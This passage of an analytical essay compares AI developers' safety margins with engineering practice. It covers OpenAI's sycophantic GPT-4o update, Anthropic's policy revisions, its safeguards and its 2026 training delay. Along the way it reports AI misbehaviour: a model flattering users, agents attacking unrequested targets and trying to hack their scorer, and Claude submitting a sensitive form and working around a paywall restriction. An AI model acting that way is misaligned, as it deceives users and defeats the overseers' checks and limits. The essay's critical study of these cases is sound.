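| Hands-on use by expert testers | Anything the other checks missed | Some felt the behavior was slightly off |

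A few experts felt uneasy about an OpenAI update that had good numbers. OpenAI launched it anyway, mainly because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor check for sycophancy because people often like flattery. Sycophancy can therefore raise a chatbot's ratings, whereas a hidden crack does not improve a bridge's record. The testers' unease was better evidence than it seemed, because they were judging the model against OpenAI's written standards rather than by whether they enjoyed the conversation. But their complaint was vague. Some were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk for a while.

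A small trial would probably have missed rare harms in any case. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If the update had led 1 in 100,000 of them into serious trouble each week, 5,000 people would have been affected. A one-week trial with 10,000 users would have had about a 90% chance of including no such cases.

OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April 2025 and completed it the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

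The case closely fits Starbuck and Milliken's warning about making several changes at once, but it is weaker evidence that past success erodes safety margins. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year. That record may have made another update seem routine, especially since the company expected the change to be subtle and did not announce it in advance. But the review doesn't mention the record as a reason for launching. OpenAI's error was to trust a favorable test beyond the range in which it was valid.

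OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to blocking launches over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when user trials look good. These improvements came only after the failure had reached the public.

### The promise to relax ChatGPT

On 14 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health. He said OpenAI had now mitigated the serious problems and had new tools, so it could safely relax the restrictions in most cases. He also said ChatGPT would get more personality within weeks, and that verified adults could use it for erotica from December.

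OpenAI justified the loosening by citing better safeguards, but its claim to have dealt with the serious problems was also a claim of success. It had much less time to observe the results than Utah's medical pilots allow, and Altman's announcement gave no figures. The company released a warmer-sounding model that November. It postponed the erotic content and then, according to the Financial Times, shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. OpenAI had therefore not kept its promise to lift the clearest restriction by then, so success did not make the loosening inevitable.

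### Anthropic's safety buffer

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and other developers later adopted similar frameworks. That version included something close to a numerical safety margin. It required a sixfold buffer between a current model and the point at which it might become dangerous, measured in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. Anthropic also had to test again after every fourfold increase, so a model with exactly the required buffer would still have had a 1.5-fold buffer at its next test.

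Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure for the buffer in October 2024. According to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the science of testing was not mature enough to determine what the buffer should be. The company instead required an affirmative case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Anthropic (2026) admits that one set of its earlier tests was not designed to establish the buffer, but says this posed minimal risk because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly.

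An engineer who doesn't know how strong a beam is would normally make it thicker. Anthropic faced similar uncertainty but removed its numerical buffer. This was defensible, since a buffer that nobody can measure gives little protection and may give false comfort, but it left outsiders with no figure to check.

The same revision gave Anthropic six months instead of three before it had to retest a model it had kept improving after initial training. Its latest tests had finished three days late, and the company said that rushing had made tests worse. The reason is plausible and a three-day delay is minor, but Anthropic still missed its own limit, judged that no harm had followed, and then moved the limit.

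On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its next security standard, ASL-3, so that it no longer covered theft of a model by sophisticated insiders. The company argued that the main danger at this level came from many people getting past a model's safeguards, and that very few employees would be capable of theft. Eight days later it activated ASL-3 for the first time. The argument may be right, but the timing gives some support to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's complaint, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the requirements "got changed somewhat when inconvenient".

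### The end of the pause commitment

Until 2026 Anthropic described its policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The commitment implied that it would pause if necessary. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that language.

Anthropic gave competition as the reason. It argued that if one developer stopped to add protections while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. The recommendations include security strong enough to prevent even governments from stealing a model.

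*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how the exception for competition grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The 2024 version let it loosen them if a rival was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent protections. The 2026 version starts with weaker requirements for future models, which Anthropic raises if it has a clear lead or its rivals raise theirs too. Each revision looks moderate, but the total change since 2023 is large.

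Williams and Freund were critical of Anthropic's new policy at first but became more positive. They thought the company had been unlikely to pause anyway, and that it was better to admit this than to maintain a promise it would not honor. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could trigger a very expensive response. The new policy did not lower any existing protection, and it requires risk reports every three to six months, including on some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

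They also worried that some of the eleven other companies that had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's might now copy its weaker promises but not its new reports. This resembles Petroski's account of how designers copy a successful bridge but leave out the parts that seem unnecessary. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, expected some people to be upset. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he points out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, although people could easily have got the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast".

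Competition seems an incomplete explanation, because Anthropic moved the limit just as its models were getting close to it. Under the old policy, a model able to do the work of a junior Anthropic researcher would have required a written case that its risks were under control. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that its latest model had not crossed this threshold but that ruling it out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, the new policy replaced this threshold with a much higher one, a doubling of the pace of AI progress. Anthropic did not abandon the subject, as it had by then promised separate reports on the risk of sabotage by its models.

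Anthropic has since tightened some parts of the policy and loosened others. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, requires at least 200 employees to see the complete risk reports, where previously all staff with regular clearance had to see them. Anthropic said it made this change to maintain secrecy as the company grows.

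### Stronger protections for stronger models

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025 with the release of Claude Opus 4. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone make a chemical or biological weapon, though it had not established this. It added protection because it was uncertain, as engineers traditionally do with a factor of safety.

The protections work in layers. AI classifiers check requests and answers in real time, other systems look for misuse afterwards, and Anthropic pays outsiders who find jailbreaks, which are ways to make a model ignore its restrictions. Other controls make the model harder to steal. If one layer misses a dangerous request, another may catch it, much as Roebling's stays could limit movement that his trusses had failed to prevent.

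In April 2026 Anthropic went further with Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company offered it only to selected organizations. On 9 November, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*, it released a newer model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to the public with strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organizations working in those fields can apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. OpenAI eventually published all of GPT-2, but Anthropic's restriction depends on who the user is and what the model can do for them.

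### The November 2026 delay

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend, and to protect it better against theft. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It was moving more than 100 technical staff into safety and security work. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic would wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable.

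Amodei said that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had caused the delay. He wrote that Anthropic had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). The delay is stronger evidence than Waymo's pauses against the claim that only a serious failure stops fine-tuning, because Waymo's cars had already driven into closed lanes.

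But Amodei's wider change of mind did follow failures. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he had called for slower progress. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) gives two reasons for this. One was that AI had started to speed up its own development. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a group of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that was scoring them. Anthropic had also reported cybersecurity incidents with its own models in July and September. It seems to have learned from these warnings and from another company's trouble, as Madsen and colleagues found airlines do.

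The size of the sacrifice is debatable. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead, so the delay could cost Anthropic a lot commercially. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls it a step in the right direction that does not go far enough. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the right choices can make the risks of AI very small, but still considers a full stop "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard Anthropic is trying to set for the industry "woefully inadequate".

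Lotz (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the announcement also came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. A reputation for caution may be good for business, but delaying a product is probably not the easiest way to please new shareholders. The delay's value for safety depends mostly on how much the protections improve during it. Anthropic says it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, though it will be judging its own progress.

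### Signs of fine-tuning at AI developers

The best evidence that AI deployment repeats fine-tuning, in which past success erodes safety margins, is how developers argue that their newest models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) gives four reasons to think that its models do not have severe, hidden and pervasive misalignment. One is that "experience with prior Anthropic models" suggests it is unlikely. The report rates this reason as highly as the direct tests of the models' alignment, and more highly than the two reasons based on how training works. One limitation it lists is that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale".

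The engineers who reviewed the Tacoma Narrows design reasoned similarly when they cited the George Washington Bridge. Experience with earlier AI models is evidence, and Anthropic does not rely on it alone. But each new model is more capable than the earlier ones, and nobody knows at what point that experience stops applying.

The revisions to the rules also support this case. Anthropic relaxed its security standard eight days before the deadline to meet it, and replaced a research threshold two weeks after saying the threshold was becoming hard to rule out. Competition gave developers a reason to want weaker requirements, and the lack of a catastrophe may have helped them believe they were safe, much as money and past success combined at Tacoma.

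The evidence is weakest on whether past success led AI companies to loosen their safeguards. Public documents show what the companies changed and the reasons they gave, but rarely show anyone arguing that a safeguard could be dropped because nothing bad had happened. The space shuttle's flight reviews do show engineers making that argument, so the evidence that success eroded safety margins is much stronger for NASA.

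### Growing safeguards and early failures

The opposite view is that the overall trend counts against fine-tuning, in which protections get weaker as a product succeeds, because many protections on AI models have become stronger. In 2019 OpenAI's main safeguard on GPT-2 was to delay publishing it. By 2026 the leading models had classifiers, monitoring, restricted access and outside reviews.

This is a good argument against the idea that developers simply strip away protection. It does not show that the safety margin has grown, because the margin depends on the load as well as the strength. If a bridge's strength rises from 100 tonnes to 200 while its heaviest truck goes from 25 tonnes to 150, the margin falls from 75 tonnes to 50 and the factor of safety from 4 to 1.33. Amodei's reason for slowing down was that risk prevention needed time to keep up with capability.

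Gradual deployment can also reveal small failures before they become large ones. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic update within days of releasing it. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of misbehavior with minimal real-world impact. In one, Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. Some of the cases involved government websites, and Anthropic notified the agencies. A company that investigates and publishes such cases is treating near misses as warnings, which NASA did not consistently do with foam.

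Early detection works best for faults that are common, visible and reversible. With hundreds of millions of users, even an unusual fault shows up quickly. But the disasters developers worry about most, such as an engineered disease or an AI system that conceals its aims, might not begin with many small, obvious failures. Anthropic described the October cases as much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had already reported, so the small failures did not all come first.

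### No agreed measure of the margin

AI developers have no agreed unit for measuring how far a model is from causing serious harm. Engineers who disagreed about what broke the Dee bridge could still agree on how to measure a load in tons.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is difficult to apply. Version 3.4 of the policy defines it as a doubling of the rate of progress, plausibly caused by AI itself. If computing power and training methods each normally improve threefold in a year, effective compute grows ninefold. At double the rate, two years' growth would happen in one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). To judge whether the threshold has been met, somebody has to estimate how fast progress would have been without AI and how much of the change AI explains. Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026 and admitted that it had "proven difficult to operationalize".

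In November 2026 the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, it had published an assessment that its newest released model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's rate of progress and the second is about a single model.

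METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had meanwhile examined confidential evidence from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the warning threshold. The public cannot easily check this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the reviewers found most informative, and much of it could be interpreted in several ways anyway.

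Without a way to measure a safety margin, neither critics nor developers can prove whether it has shrunk. If reviewers with confidential access can't settle whether a model crossed a threshold, a company under pressure can easily choose the more convenient answer. Companies don't always do so, as Anthropic showed when it announced that it had met the threshold.

### Models that last for months

The Point Pleasant Bridge stood for about forty years while the traffic on it grew heavier. AI models seldom stay in use long enough to build such a long record. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* explains that the company regularly retires older models as safer and more capable ones launch, and OpenAI changed GPT-4o about every ten weeks in its first year.

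Rapid replacement has some advantages. A hidden fault in one model may disappear with it, and each launch is a chance to test again and add new protections. Developers can also restore the previous month's model within 24 hours, which was impossible with a structure like the Tacoma Narrows Bridge.

Rapid replacement also means that developers know each model less well. By the time they have learned how one behaves in unusual situations, they may be selling its successor. The organization outlasts each model and keeps its testing habits, its confidence and its view of which risks were exaggerated. If success erodes anything at an AI developer, it is therefore more likely to erode these habits than the strength of any particular model. This could happen faster than the thirty years Petroski allowed for engineers to forget a disaster, because staff may see several launches go well in a single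 year.

### Adversaries who adapt

People who look for weak points in a model share what they find, so its safety margin can shrink even when the model, its safeguards and its ordinary users stay the same.

As with coding agents, a period without incidents is hard to interpret. A classifier may have blocked every serious attempt, or determined attackers may have used a weaker model that was easier to jailbreak. In its policy, Anthropic says it expects to keep meeting its own standard for ordinary chemical and biological misuse, but "cannot make guarantees about an evolving landscape with continually adaptive attackers".

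Developers can respond by attacking their own systems. In February 2026 Anthropic set a goal of building a method that would find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in its reward program combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had compared an automated system's results with those from rewards it offered between 20 April and 11 September for breaking its biological weapons classifiers.

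Such a test is stronger evidence than a period without incidents, but it goes out of date faster than a load test on a beam. A test in September covers only the methods that people and machines had thought of by then, so Anthropic would have to keep repeating it even if it never changed the model.
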